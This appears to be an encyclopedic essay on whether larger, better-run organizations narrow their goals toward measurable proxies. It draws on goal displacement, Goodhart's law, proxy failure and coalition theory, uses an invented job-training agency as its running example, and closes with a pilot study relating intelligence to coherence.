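# Do More Capable Organizations Narrow Their Goals to What Can Be Measured?

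## What it means for an organization to narrow its goals

Organizations, such as hospitals, charities, firms, schools and government agencies, are groups of people who coordinate their work through formal procedures to reach stated ends. Many begin with broad purposes that are hard to count, such as health, learning or relief from poverty. Since the early twentieth century, sociologists have reported that organizations tend to narrow these purposes, in practice if not on paper, toward something easier to achieve or count. Management scholars later described much the same thing in firms. It is much less clear whether this narrowing gets worse as organizations become larger, richer and better run, partly because researchers have used "goal", "narrow" and "capable" to mean several different things. An organization can change in one of these senses without changing in the others.

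An invented example helps distinguish them. A town has lost its main employer, and the state government pays for a job-training agency there. The agency's charter gives it three aims: to bring people lasting work, restore their dignity, and help the local economy grow. The state judges the agency only by the number of trainees it places in a job within 90 days of the end of their course.

### Official and operative goals

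The charter sets out the agency's official goals. *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, a section of an OpenStax management textbook, defines these as the general aims that an organization expresses in its charter, annual report and public statements. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1961 that such statements are a poor guide to what organizations do, and distinguished them from operative goals, the ends that an organization's actual policies serve. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general" and explains that the vagueness keeps them from offending anyone. Operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other aims will receive less, so fewer people agree to them.

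An observer would find the agency's operative goals by looking at whom it admits, where its counseling hours go, and which caseworkers it promotes. If it regularly turns away 58-year-old machinists in favor of 24-year-old graduates who would have found work anyway, then quick placement is an operative goal, whatever goals its charter lists.

An organization's official goals can change much more slowly than the goals it actually pursues. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, includes Perrow's summary of his own study of a general hospital, where control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to administrators. The official goals changed only gradually. Meanwhile, the hospital turned from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, gave research more weight relative to teaching, and started programs that competed with non-Jewish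 hospitals, a kind of competition it had earlier avoided.

So an unchanged charter is no evidence that an organization has kept its purposes. But observers have to infer operative goals, and they can disagree, as Perrow acknowledged. When the US National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis moved from polio alone to a range of diseases, one could say it had adopted a new goal. One could also say that the goal had always been research on disease, or keeping the foundation alive, or keeping its executives in prestigious positions, and that only the means had changed. Anyone who claims that an organization has narrowed its goals needs to choose the level of description beforehand. Otherwise they can find narrowing, or its absence, more or less at will.

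An older worry is that an organization cannot want anything. Richard Cyert and James March, who founded the behavioral theory of the firm, held in 1963 that only individuals, not groups, have goals, as Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018) recount in *Organizational Goals*. Cyert and March treated a firm's goals as the running result of bargains among shareholders, managers, employees and others. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, gave a different answer in 1964, which Linder and Foss (2018) summarize in *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals*. He held that an organization's goals break down into the constraints that its roles place on the people who fill them, and that those constraints are only indirectly related to anyone's reasons for taking the job. A caseworker at the agency may care only about her salary, but her role still requires her to keep within a budget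 for each trainee, deal only with licensed employers, and file a placement report by day 90. If she leaves, the same constraints will shape her successor's decisions. We can therefore speak of the agency's goals without imagining the agency as a single mind, which is the mistake Simon warned against.

### Proxies, displacement and drift

The placement figure is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of something they value but cannot measure as easily. It stands in for lasting work and carries almost no information about dignity or local growth. Kerr gives the example of university grades, which signal how much a student knows. Graduate schools, employers and parents reward the grades themselves, so students use files of old examinations, buy term papers and plagiarize.

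Goodhart's law describes how a proxy can fail under this sort of pressure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Suppose that before the state cared about the figure, agencies with many 90-day placements also had many trainees still working two years later. Once money depends on the figure, an agency can raise it by steering people into warehouse jobs that end in January. The state can then no longer use the figure to learn who has lasting work.

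Goal displacement is a change in people's ends, whereas Goodhart's law concerns the usefulness of a statistic. The classic account is in Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), in an essay first published in 1940. Merton argued that an effective bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably, so it instills strict devotion to the rules, and more of it than the work requires, as a safety margin. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake and cannot adapt to cases the rule-makers did not foresee. As Merton put it, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials withheld Balchen's citizenship papers because the expedition had broken his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent the time on a ship under the American flag and at an American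 base in Antarctica.

Nothing in that story involves a number. The means that took over was a residence rule. In other cases it is the organization's own survival. Robert Michels, whose 1911 study of German socialist parties and unions began this line of research, argued that leaders need a strong organization to carry out a radical program, grow more and more concerned with protecting it, and end by trading the program for modest reforms, as Blau and colleagues summarize him. A score can play the same part. At the agency, displacement has happened when the staff regard 90-day placements as what the agency is for. (Two neighboring terms are surrogation, which means treating a measure as the thing it stands for, and decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal goals and its conduct.)

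Displacement and Goodhart's law often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Caseworkers who care a great deal about finding people lasting work may still pad the figure because the agency would otherwise close, so the proxy fails even though nobody's goals have changed. Displacement occurs alone when the staff forget the charter altogether in a town where a quick job nearly always turns into a lasting one, because the proxy still works there.

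Perrow thought scholars saw goal displacement too often. He wrote that many of the examples in the literature did not concern goals at all. In some, people clung to methods that no longer suited the situation. Others showed plain inefficiency, and in some the researcher had applied an unrealistic standard. He added that many organizations would fall into disorder if employees could drop the rules and act on their own partial view of the goals.

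Mission drift, the broadest of these terms, covers any lasting move of an organization's activity away from its stated purpose. If the agency starts selling courses to firms for staff who already have jobs, it has drifted, and its range of activities has grown. Drift can also replace one activity with another. The leaders of the Townsend organization, an American pressure group for older people, went along with a change from political action to recreation as the movement declined. A finding of mission drift is therefore no evidence of narrowing until someone establishes the direction of the change.

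### Three kinds of narrowing

An organization can narrow its goals in three ways: it can pursue fewer goals, it can restate its goals in measurable form, or its people can shift their effort to whatever part of the work someone measures. These are easy to confuse, but the distinction matters because each can occur without the others.

Suppose the agency's board decides that growth is the town council's responsibility and removes it from the charter and the budget. The agency has then narrowed its goals from three to two without anyone measuring anything.

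Suppose instead that the board keeps all three aims and puts a number on each: the share of trainees in work after two years, their answers to a yearly survey about respect on the job, and the count of new employers in town. If the caseworkers still divide their week as before, the organization has made its goals measurable without narrowing them.

In another case, the board plays no part. The charter still lists its three aims, and the agency's policies on admission, spending and promotion are unchanged. But the state starts to publish the placement figure, which it has collected for years as a routine statistic. Caseworkers quietly spend fewer afternoons with people who have lost their confidence, and use the time to telephone employers. Effort has moved to the measured part of the work, though no one has dropped or restated a goal.

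In practice, people often do shift their effort toward what a number measures. *Structuring the situation* (2023), a review of research on goals in organizations, argues that when managers give a numeric form to a goal that is ambiguous or has many sides, attention typically narrows to the part they measure. Managers use numbers anyway because numbers fit their accounting systems and let them impose stricter incentives, and because many people believe that anything important should be measurable. The review also allows for a better outcome, in which a manager watches the number but keeps the broad goal in mind, so that a poor result prompts a look at things the number leaves out. After a bad quarter for placements, for example, the agency's director might ask former trainees how their employers treat them. Which response is more common is an empirical question.

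A measurable goal is not necessarily a worse one. Vagueness can hide neglect, because if the agency promises only dignity and growth, nobody can show that it has failed. Kerr allowed that simple, quantifiable standards may succeed in the highly predictable parts of an organization, though he expected them to cause goal displacement anywhere else. Peter Blau, in his part of the encyclopedia survey, described a benefit that has little to do with efficiency. When superiors judged officials by impersonal criteria, the officials became so concerned with results that they set aside their personal feelings about clients. A caseworker who dislikes ex-prisoners then still has a reason to find them jobs. Blau also reported a drawback: evaluation by statistics could cause anxiety and competition, which officials relieved by consulting one another informally. Sometimes the measure also states the aim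 better. "Still in work after two years" defines lasting work more precisely than the charter does.

Scholars disagree about whether a goal must be measurable. Kotlar and colleagues (2018) define organizational goals as desired outcomes that people can use to guide action and appraise performance, and distinguish them from measurable targets. *Organizational Goals, Outcomes, and the Assessment of Performance* (Aguilera, De Massis and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with that article, cites it for a definition of a goal as an aspiration level on a measurable outcome. Under the 2023 definition, dignity is not a goal of the agency until someone finds a way to measure it, so measuring it cannot narrow the agency's goals. The 2018 definition is more useful here because it allows that a goal can lose something when an organization turns it into a measurable target.

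### Three kinds of capability

Capability, an organization's power to get things done, can also mean several things. It can mean size, in staff, budget or clients. It can mean management capacity, which is how well an organization plans, monitors, coordinates and controls its resources. Or it can mean spare resources, the money and skilled time left over after the current workload. An agency may have plenty of one and little of another. A statewide agency with 900 caseworkers may not know which of its offices do good work. A small agency with a good director and a decent database may know exactly what its trainees need but lack the money to provide it. A third may have a large bequest and spend it badly.

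These could push goals in opposite directions. Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy Merton set out to correct, expected large groups with complex tasks to divide the work among specialists and bind them with rules. Merton's officials come to treat such rules as sacred. The statewide agency may have people who handle only placement reports. Spare resources may have the reverse effect. Cyert and March called them organizational slack, and proposed that they encourage an organization to pursue a variety of goals that it would cut back in leaner times. The bequest could pay for confidence classes that nobody counts. The effect of management capacity is the hardest to predict. Better monitoring gives managers more precise figures to guide their decisions, and also a better chance of noticing that a figure no longer reflects what it was meant to measure.

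Age also complicates the comparison. Perrow cites William Starbuck, a scholar of organizational growth, who held that commitment to goals is likely to be high in young organizations and to fade as members find satisfaction in one another's company. Since large organizations are often old, an apparent difference between large and small agencies may be due to age. The way a study measures capability can also determine its result. If researchers measured capability by placement rates, the agencies that cared only about placements would look the most capable. This is a real risk because, as Aguilera and colleagues complain, most performance research measures neither the organization's goals nor those of its stakeholders.

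There are four competing accounts of how capability and narrowing are related. In the first, capability causes narrowing, because larger and better-run organizations rely more on rules, specialists and figures. In the second, growth widens or blurs goals, because it brings more resources and more groups to satisfy. In the third, people narrow their work when someone rewards or publicizes one part of it, however capable the organization is. In the fourth, organizations become capable because their goals are narrow.

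## The case that capability brings narrowing

The claim that capability causes narrowing is the oldest of the four accounts, but its supporters rarely set out all its steps. Taken together, their writings describe five, each leading to the next. We can illustrate these steps by supposing that the job-training agency grows from six caseworkers in one town to 900 across the state. Capability here means size, except where noted.

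1. Growth forces delegation. The director once knew every trainee by name. Now she has to let the managers of 40 offices decide whom to admit.
2. Delegation forces control at a distance. She cannot sit in on the counseling sessions, so she needs some other way to learn what happens in them.
3. Control at a distance requires standard, countable reports. She cannot rank 40 letters from 40 managers, but she can rank 40 placement rates.
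4. Careers and budgets come to depend on the reports. An office with a low rate loses staff, and its manager misses a promotion.
5. Staff then serve the reports. Caseworkers turn away the machinist and admit the graduate.

An argument with this many steps needs every step to be strong. If each step held in four out of five organizations, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold in only about a third of them. The classic authors cited for it each wrote about one or two steps, and some of their findings count against the others.

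### Growth, delegation and the loss of control

The step from growth to delegation has the best support. In *Oligarchy*, a selection from the English edition of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels argues that ten thousand party members cannot meet regularly in one place, and that no orator could make himself heard if they did. Small groups could manage without handing over much power. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a representative needed written authority signed by every member to negotiate wages, and the accounts stayed open so that anyone could learn bookkeeping and take over. Many early English unions chose delegates in rotation or by lot.

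These arrangements disappeared as the work became harder. Delegates came to need legal knowledge and a gift for speaking, and the German socialists opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train them. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labor movement or found a post in it as soon as the course ended, and the other 40 went back to manual labor.

Even Michels's critics grant much of this. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties, at least, tend to fall under the control of the full-time officials who emerge within them. Researchers have since tested the idea on wikis, websites that their users write together. May (2013), in *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, departs further from the usual reading and argues that Michels gave a favorable account of how well organization and democracy fit together. Participants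 in this dispute agree that large parties delegate, but disagree about what the members lose as a result.

Michels's evidence gives much weaker support to the step from delegation to control at a distance. In his account, the members delegate and then lose control. They get only "summary reports" and an occasional committee of inquiry, and they understand too little of the business to challenge what they read. They also cannot easily replace a leader who has spent years learning the work, and the leaders know it. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned after falling out with the party's members over a general strike. The voters re-elected all but three. The reports therefore did little to constrain the people who wrote them. As the organization grew, those people came instead to serve the party itself, with its treasury, newspapers and salaried posts.

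The American sociologist Philip Selznick described a different loss of control in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate power and improve life across a poor river basin. The agency handed much of its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers. Its leaders justified this as grass-roots democracy, and the arrangement also won over local interests that might have fought the agency. Selznick called the process cooptation, by which he meant taking outside groups into an organization's policymaking to head off threats to its stability or existence.

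The TVA gave up some of its aims in return for this support. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke mainly for better-off farmers, and the TVA's own agricultural staff took the same side. They opposed the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency for poor farmers and tenants, and pressed the TVA to drop its plan for wide strips of public land around the reservoirs. Black colleges got almost no part in the fertilizer program. Later scholars have questioned how much of the agency's character cooptation can explain. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, lists conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination" among the critical events.

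Both stories concern goal displacement, but in neither did a measure replace the original goal. Michels's socialists gave up revolution to keep their party safe, and the TVA gave up public land to keep its allies. Members, dues and votes are easy to count, so a party that pursues its own survival will look much like one that pursues higher numbers. But Michels's leaders wanted members because members kept the party going, and they would have wanted them just as much if nobody had counted them. Writers who cite Michels and Selznick to show that organizations drift toward the measurable are using evidence for a different claim.

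### Why distant managers ask for numbers

Merton's account of officials who come to value rules for their own sake is closer to the five-link argument, because the rules he describes control people whom nobody can watch. Capability here means management capacity. Since Merton traced the problem to the discipline that makes a bureaucracy effective, a better-disciplined office should be more prone to it. The French sociologist Crozier observed that researchers after Merton came to treat bureaucratic routine as part of a vicious circle, in which managers respond to a rule's failures by adding more rules. Still, a rule can be standard without being countable, like the residence rule in Balchen's case.

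In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter explained why an organization might move from rules to numbers. He called quantification a "technology of distance". A figure produced by a fixed procedure means roughly the same to a stranger as to the person who calculated it, so people who do not know or trust one another can use it. This explanation fits the director with 40 offices very well.

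Porter's cases, however, suggest that distrust matters more than size. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbors, made its cost-benefit analysis increasingly formal in the mid-twentieth century as railroads, power companies and rival federal agencies attacked its projects. French state engineers also calculated a great deal, but they belonged to a secure elite and could rely more openly on their own judgment. British actuaries in the nineteenth century told Parliament that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary in judging whether an insurer was sound. Porter's argument applies to strong organizations too, since the Corps was hardly weak, but it implies that a large agency whose funders trust it could get by with fewer numbers than a small one under suspicion.

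In *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, the management scholar William Ouchi (1980) asks how organizations get people to contribute when each might prefer to do less. He explains that a bureaucracy must put a value on each person's contribution and pay for it fairly, and its members must accept their superiors' right to make that judgment. If members stop thinking the exchange is fair, they hold back effort. This gives managers a reason to want measures even when they could otherwise trust their staff.

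But Ouchi's earlier article, *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, lists bureaucracy as one of three methods of control, alongside markets and what Ouchi called clans. In a market, prices provide the control, because buyers can compare what they get with what others offer. In a clan, long training and shared values bring people's aims so close together that managers have much less need to measure what each person does. Clans suit work such as research, where nobody can readily measure the results or fully specify the methods, and where a numerical target would do the most damage.

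For this reason, the step from control at a distance to countable reports seems the weakest part of the argument. Distance does create a need for information, but managers can meet it in several ways. The agency's director could recruit caseworkers who already care about lasting work, move managers between offices every few years, or send experienced staff to read case files at another office for a week. These methods all cost more than a spreadsheet, but a rich organization can afford them more easily than a poor one. Spare resources might therefore reduce the reliance on countable reports that size increases, though both are forms of capability.

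Countable reports may also have no effect on the work they describe. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) about the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors could seldom judge the quality of care or teaching themselves, so they checked whether the organization had a system for judging it, and organizations produced records of such systems. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. An organization could set up a separate unit to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carried on as before, which is a form of decoupling. Or the auditors' way of thinking could spread through the daily work, which he called colonization.

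Only colonization narrows what an organization pursues. A hospital with 5,000 staff can more easily afford a separate office to deal with auditors than a clinic with 12 can, where the doctor who fills in the forms also sees the patients. Size could therefore protect unmeasured work as well as threaten it, and Power's argument does not establish which effect is larger.

### When careers depend on the reports, and when they don't

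Merton gave an early reason to expect careers to depend on whatever superiors can check. He noted that a bureaucrat's career is planned around graded promotions, regular raises and a pension, all of which reward conformity. An official with 20 years toward a pension has a lot to lose by making an irregular decision, even if it is a good one.

However, well-run firms do not always tie pay to what they measure. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a review of failed measures in several sciences, recount that economists long puzzled over why so many businesses pay fixed wages. The answer from formal models was that a firm should reward a measure less strongly when employees can raise it without helping the firm. On this view, a competent manager who knows that the placement rate is a poor guide will tie less pay to it. Management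 capacity then breaks the chain at the point where reports begin to decide careers.

People sometimes work to improve a reported measure even when it affects nobody's pay. V. F. Ridgway made this point in 1956, in an article that helped make measurement central to the debate. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* gives his most quoted claim, that staff are likely to read even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. If he was right, measurement can narrow goals without being tied to pay. But this can happen in small organizations too, such as a charity with five employees whose director pins the monthly count to the kitchen wall.

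Ridgway's examples illustrate the last link. As Martin, an accounting professor, summarizes them, a public employment service judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held quick ones and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators in a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month. Toward the end of each month they picked easy cases to fill it, while some urgent but difficult ones waited. Factory managers trying to set a monthly production record put off repairs.

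Ridgway did not think more measures would solve the problem. The management writer Peter Drucker had recommended eight areas to watch, from market standing to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that each manager would then have to guess whether a gain in one area was worth a loss in another. An organization can avoid this by weighting the measures and adding them into one score, but when the US Air Force did so, the results included lower morale and antagonism between crews. These cases show that measures can do harm in different kinds of work. Ridgway chose them to show this, though, so we cannot use them to judge how often it happens or whether large organizations suffer more.

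The evidence that people respond to specific targets at all is much better. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2013), which criticizes heavy goal-setting, acknowledges that hundreds of studies in many countries have found that specific, challenging goals strongly affect behavior and raise performance. It is a separate question whether the caseworkers come to care about the placement rate itself, which philosophers call value capture, or merely act as though they did.

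Another explanation for the last link is the kind of goal an organization has. Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, connected displacement to intangible goals. When members cannot tell whether they are any closer to "dignity" or "community", they have little to guide or reassure them, and more tangible concerns, such as keeping the organization going, can take priority. This would explain why charities and schools feature so often in the literature on displacement. But it gives capability no particular role, since a village church and a national ministry of culture both have intangible goals.

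Goal displacement also occurs in organizations with almost no capability. *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor Peoples' Cooperative Farm* is a case study of a cooperative from the time of the War on Poverty, the US antipoverty programs of the 1960s. The farm struggled to raise resources locally for reasons that included low levels of education and training, economic hardship, a flawed original design and too many service projects. It had neither the management nor the money that cause displacement according to the five-link argument. This case shows that goals can shift without much capability, though one farm cannot establish that capability has no effect on how often they shift.

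### Proxy failure as a general theory

John and colleagues propose that all these cases, and many that don't involve organizations, share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. They open with colonial Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, presumably left to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the program ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

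In this theory, a regulator is any person, institution or system that acts as if it had a goal, and the goal is the state it tends to bring about. Agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and the proxy is always some output or property of the agents. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the people bringing in tails. Among peafowl, the regulator is the population of peahens, the agents are the peacocks, and the proxy is their plumage. In drug addiction, the regulator is the brain system that ranks possible actions, the agents are the neural representations competing for its resources, and dopamine signals are part of the proxy for value. Neither peacocks nor neural representations intend to cheat, so John and colleagues conclude that a proxy can fail without anyone gaming it.

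They argue that regulators can almost never do without proxies. A regulator cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee everything that an action will lead to, and has to rank its options somehow, which pushes it toward a single scale. Pressure toward failure then arises under two conditions:

- Feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents, and the higher the stakes, the stronger the pressure.
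- The system is complex enough that some things raise the proxy without serving the goal, or serve the goal without raising the proxy.

At the training agency, good teaching raises the placement rate and also leads to lasting work. An afternoon spent counseling someone who has lost all confidence may lead to lasting work two years later, but it adds nothing to this quarter's rate. A warehouse job that ends in January adds to the rate and does little else. The state rewards the rate to encourage good teaching. It may get more of it, but it also gives caseworkers a reason to spend less time counseling and more time arranging warehouse jobs. The warehouse job is often the easiest of the three to arrange. John and colleagues think that actions that raise only the proxy tend to take less effort than actions that also serve the goal.

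According to an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), a proxy under pressure does not always become useless, and much of the research concerned what holds the pressure back. Some proxies have such a tight causal connection to the goal that nobody can raise one without the other. Others inflate but still carry information, as when every school gives higher grades and the best students still get the highest. The constraint that matters most for organizations is pressure on the regulator. A firm that pays its staff for the wrong thing loses money, and either changes the scheme or goes bankrupt. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest and spread furthest where regulators face few constraints of this kind, as in some public institutions.

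As organizations become larger and more capable, both conditions probably grow stronger. A large organization has more levels, and each level tends to steer the one below it by some proxy of its own, so there are more places where a proxy can diverge from its goal. John and colleagues cite a large bank that began to reward branch managers for customer satisfaction and soon found that it was rewarding some of its least profitable branches. More departments and more kinds of work should also mean more ways to raise a number without doing the job. But John and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet rigorously tested whether complexity makes proxies fail more. And if constraint on the regulator is what matters, a giant firm in a competitive market could do better than a small agency whose funder checks only the placement rate.

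*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with some twenty commentaries. One commentator objected that a theory meant to cover both hormones and governments should not use the words "goals" and "agents", which fit people but mislead about everything else. The commentator proposed treating proxy failure instead as a feature of adaptive control, in which systems adjust what they do in response to feedback. This objection is a serious problem for the claim that one mechanism underlies everything from addiction to school tests. It is less of a problem for what the theory implies about organizations, because they do contain people who set goals and people who respond to them.

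A second objection does apply to organizations. John and colleagues write as if a goal and its proxy were separated by a distance that can grow. A critic replied that ideas such as justice, liberty or safety have no single correct translation into a standard, so people have always used a variety of proxies for them, and trouble comes when they treat one official standard as the only one. The critic also disputed the Hanoi story, arguing that French sewers in a tropical climate had made an ideal home for rats and that the bounty was part of a wider set of exploitative colonial practices. Better counting would not have fixed those problems. In the training agency's case, "dignity" may not be a hidden quantity that a survey measures more or less well. If it isn't, it makes little sense to ask how far the survey has diverged from it, though one can still ask whether the agency has stopped doing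 things that its trainees would recognize as respectful.

Another commentator noted that institutions often adopted metrics because personal judgments were unjust, and described the failure of proxies as a different form of corruption from the one metrics were supposed to cure. A fair test would then compare the agency's use of placement rates with the practice it replaced, in which caseworkers picked the trainees they liked.

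According to a commentary on universities, proxy failure there has gone well beyond what John and colleagues describe. Different parties make each other's proxies worse, and outsiders learn to profit from them. A university that counts publications and a publisher that earns a fee for each one can both benefit from papers that nobody needed. This can happen even if neither is large or well managed, because the problem comes from how their incentives interact.

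## The case that growth widens or blurs goals

In the five-link argument, the training agency's three aims stay the same while the agency grows from six caseworkers to 900. A real agency would probably take on more aims as it grew. The legislature might ask it to serve veterans, a foundation might pay it to run an addiction program, and the staff union might want a say in which employers it deals with. Supporters of the second account expect this to be typical. They think organizations with more size and spare resources, the two kinds of capability that matter most here, take on more goals and pursue them less consistently.

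### How coalitions collect goals

Cyert and March saw a firm's goals as the result of bargaining, and Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, explains why this bargaining tends to add new goals. Managers need support from groups that want different things, and they often cannot secure it with money or a contract, so they make promises about what the organization will do. In Gibbons's example, a business school dean might win over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. Cyert and March thought firms came to have particular goals mainly through such promises. They also had the impression that most managers spend more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

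The link to size is a reasonable inference. The director of the six-person agency needs the goodwill of the town council and a few employers, while the director of the statewide agency needs that of a governor, two legislative committees, a union and 40 office managers, and may have to promise something to each of them.

Some of these promises will conflict. According to *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* (Hu, 2012), Cyert and March held that firms can tolerate these conflicts if each department only has to reach a level it finds acceptable, and if spare resources absorb the remaining conflicts. So besides paying for secondary aims such as confidence classes, spare resources let an agency run the classes alongside a placement drive without anyone deciding which matters more.

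Growth also uses up managers' time. Hu cites the economist Edith Penrose, who argued in 1959 that fast-growing firms become less efficient at production because planning for growth distracts managers from keeping costs down.

The "garbage can" model, which March published with Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen in 1972, gives a more extreme picture. Jonaityte and Warglien explain in *Attention and organizations* that it applies where people are unsure what they want, do not fully understand how their work produces results, and drift in and out of decisions. In the model, people make most choices without solving the problems involved, because those problems have moved to another decision or nobody has raised them yet. For example, the training agency might finally approve a new office because the argument over whom it should serve has moved to a different committee. But a small charity with a muddled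 board could work this way too, so the model supports the claim about blurred goals better than the claim about growth.

### Attending to goals in turn

Cyert and March thought organizations also cope with conflicting goals by pursuing them at different times, which they called sequential attention. Jonaityte and Warglien repeat their example of a firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers. The firm can do the first and then the second, without anyone having to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Someone who watched it for only a month might conclude that it had a single goal, even though it would change direction repeatedly over five years.

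Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, tested this idea on general insurance companies. He proposed that managers decide how large their firm ought to be by comparing it with others. Firms that fell short of that size grew more, especially if they were already meeting their performance goals. This fits the second account well, because firms that were doing well had attention to spare for another aim. But the goal the insurers added, size, is as easy to measure as profit, so the study is not evidence that success leads organizations back to aims they cannot measure. Which goal comes first may also vary by industry. Kotlar and colleagues cite the same study as suggesting that service firms are likely to put profitability before size, while manufacturers may do the reverse.

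Hu looked at three goals instead of two, using data on fuel economy, safety and reliability for car models sold in the United States from 1980 to 2009. Such data don't show attention directly, so Hu inferred it from how much a car improved on each measure after doing better or worse than other cars in its class. Under strict sequential attention, managers would ignore safety until they had dealt with fuel economy. The results were less clear-cut. Hu suggested that every goal always gets some attention, and that managers shift only the rest between goals. In 2010, for example, a Toyota executive told *Automotive News* that the company was shifting engineers to safety after its recalls, at some risk of delaying new products.

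Hu then split the sample by sales. Among the better-selling models, goals competed for attention, above all fuel economy and safety. Among the models that sold less well, Hu found no interaction between any pair of goals. Hu attributed this to companies giving more resources to their successful models, whose managers can then attend to several goals at once and move between them.

This compares large and small directly, but I would not put much weight on it. "Size" here means the sales of one car model, so a slow-selling model from a giant company counts as small. Hu also called the work exploratory, and in the full sample the pattern of attention changed when Hu assumed that the better cars aimed higher than their class average.

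Having several goals also lets managers choose which one to judge performance by, and a director with six goals can nearly always find one that is going well. Hu describes research by Pino Audia and Sebastien Brion on how decision makers respond when two performance measures conflict. Managers shifted their attention to the less important measure, especially when it looked good and the more important one looked bad.

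### New demands and finished missions

Some goals come from outside the organization. Kotlar and colleagues list regulators, local communities, customers and the media among the groups that bring their own aims to a firm. They also note that governments gradually passed many laws that had social purposes and required firms to follow them. Inside the firm, a founding family may want to keep control for its children, while top managers who own few shares have typically cared most about growth.

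Large companies state more goals than they used to. Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023), in *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, used language-processing software to find the goals in letters to shareholders from the 150 largest US companies. The average rose from less than one in 1955 to more than seven in 2020. An earlier draft gave the figures as two and almost ten, so the level depends heavily on the counting method, but both versions show a rise. However, all these companies were large for their time, and law and fashion changed a great deal over those 65 years. The earlier draft also lists conformity with other companies as one factor behind stated goals. Learning whether size matters requires comparing large and small organizations in the same period, as some studies of government agencies have done.

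Success can also leave an organization in need of a new purpose. In 1955, the polio vaccine that the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, had paid Jonas Salk to develop proved effective. The foundation could have closed, but it had a national network of local chapters and a famous fundraising campaign. The sociologist David Sills, who studied the foundation's volunteers for his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, expected it to find a new use for the network and the campaign. In 1958 it announced that it would take on birth defects, arthritis and viral diseases.

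Capability plausibly mattered, because a weak charity would have had much less to carry over to a new cause. But after a period of wide-ranging aims, the foundation concentrated on birth defects and the health of mothers and babies, so it eventually replaced one fairly specific purpose with another.

The World Bank added new goals to its old ones. Governments founded it in 1944 to finance postwar reconstruction and development. Over the following decades, its work spread to poverty, economic reform, the environment, corruption and countries recovering from war. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director, called this "mission creep" in a 2001 article in *Foreign Affairs* and argued that the bank's mission had become too complex to manage. The bank's money and expertise made it an obvious choice for handling new problems. This is the clearest case of capability attracting goals, although Einhorn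 was criticizing one institution and did not compare it with weaker ones.

### Are smarter institutions less coherent?

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small pilot experiment on whether observers associate intelligence with coherence. To Sohl-Dickstein, some arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence seemed to assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one well-defined goal with great consistency, but people and institutions did not appear to behave that way.

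Four people drew up lists of machine learning models, nonhuman organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six different people ranked them by coherence. The instructions defined intelligence as capability, regardless of how effectively the entity used it. Coherence meant how well one could explain an entity's behavior as the pursuit of a single, fixed and consistent set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters the hypothesis.

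The institutions one group ranked as smarter tended to be those the other group ranked as less coherent. The US Congress ranked among the least coherent. The same pattern appeared among living creatures and among machine learning models.

Sohl-Dickstein presented the result as suggestive. The raters were acquaintances with similar training in neuroscience or machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They also gave opinions about institutions, whereas a stronger test would measure what institutions do. For organizations, Sohl-Dickstein proposed estimating the share of staff, money or time spent on activities with no direct link to the mission. Researchers studied the behavior of AI models in 2026.

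Critics argued that the list of institutions was skewed because people asked to name institutions think of notable ones. An institution can become notable by being very capable or by pursuing one thing very consistently, so those that do neither are rarely named. Among the institutions on the list, capability and consistency will then tend to be negatively related, even if they are unrelated in the world at large. Critics also objected that smarter entities act in more kinds of situations, so their behavior looks more varied and is harder for an outsider to interpret. A national government may look less coherent than a chess club partly because it does much more.

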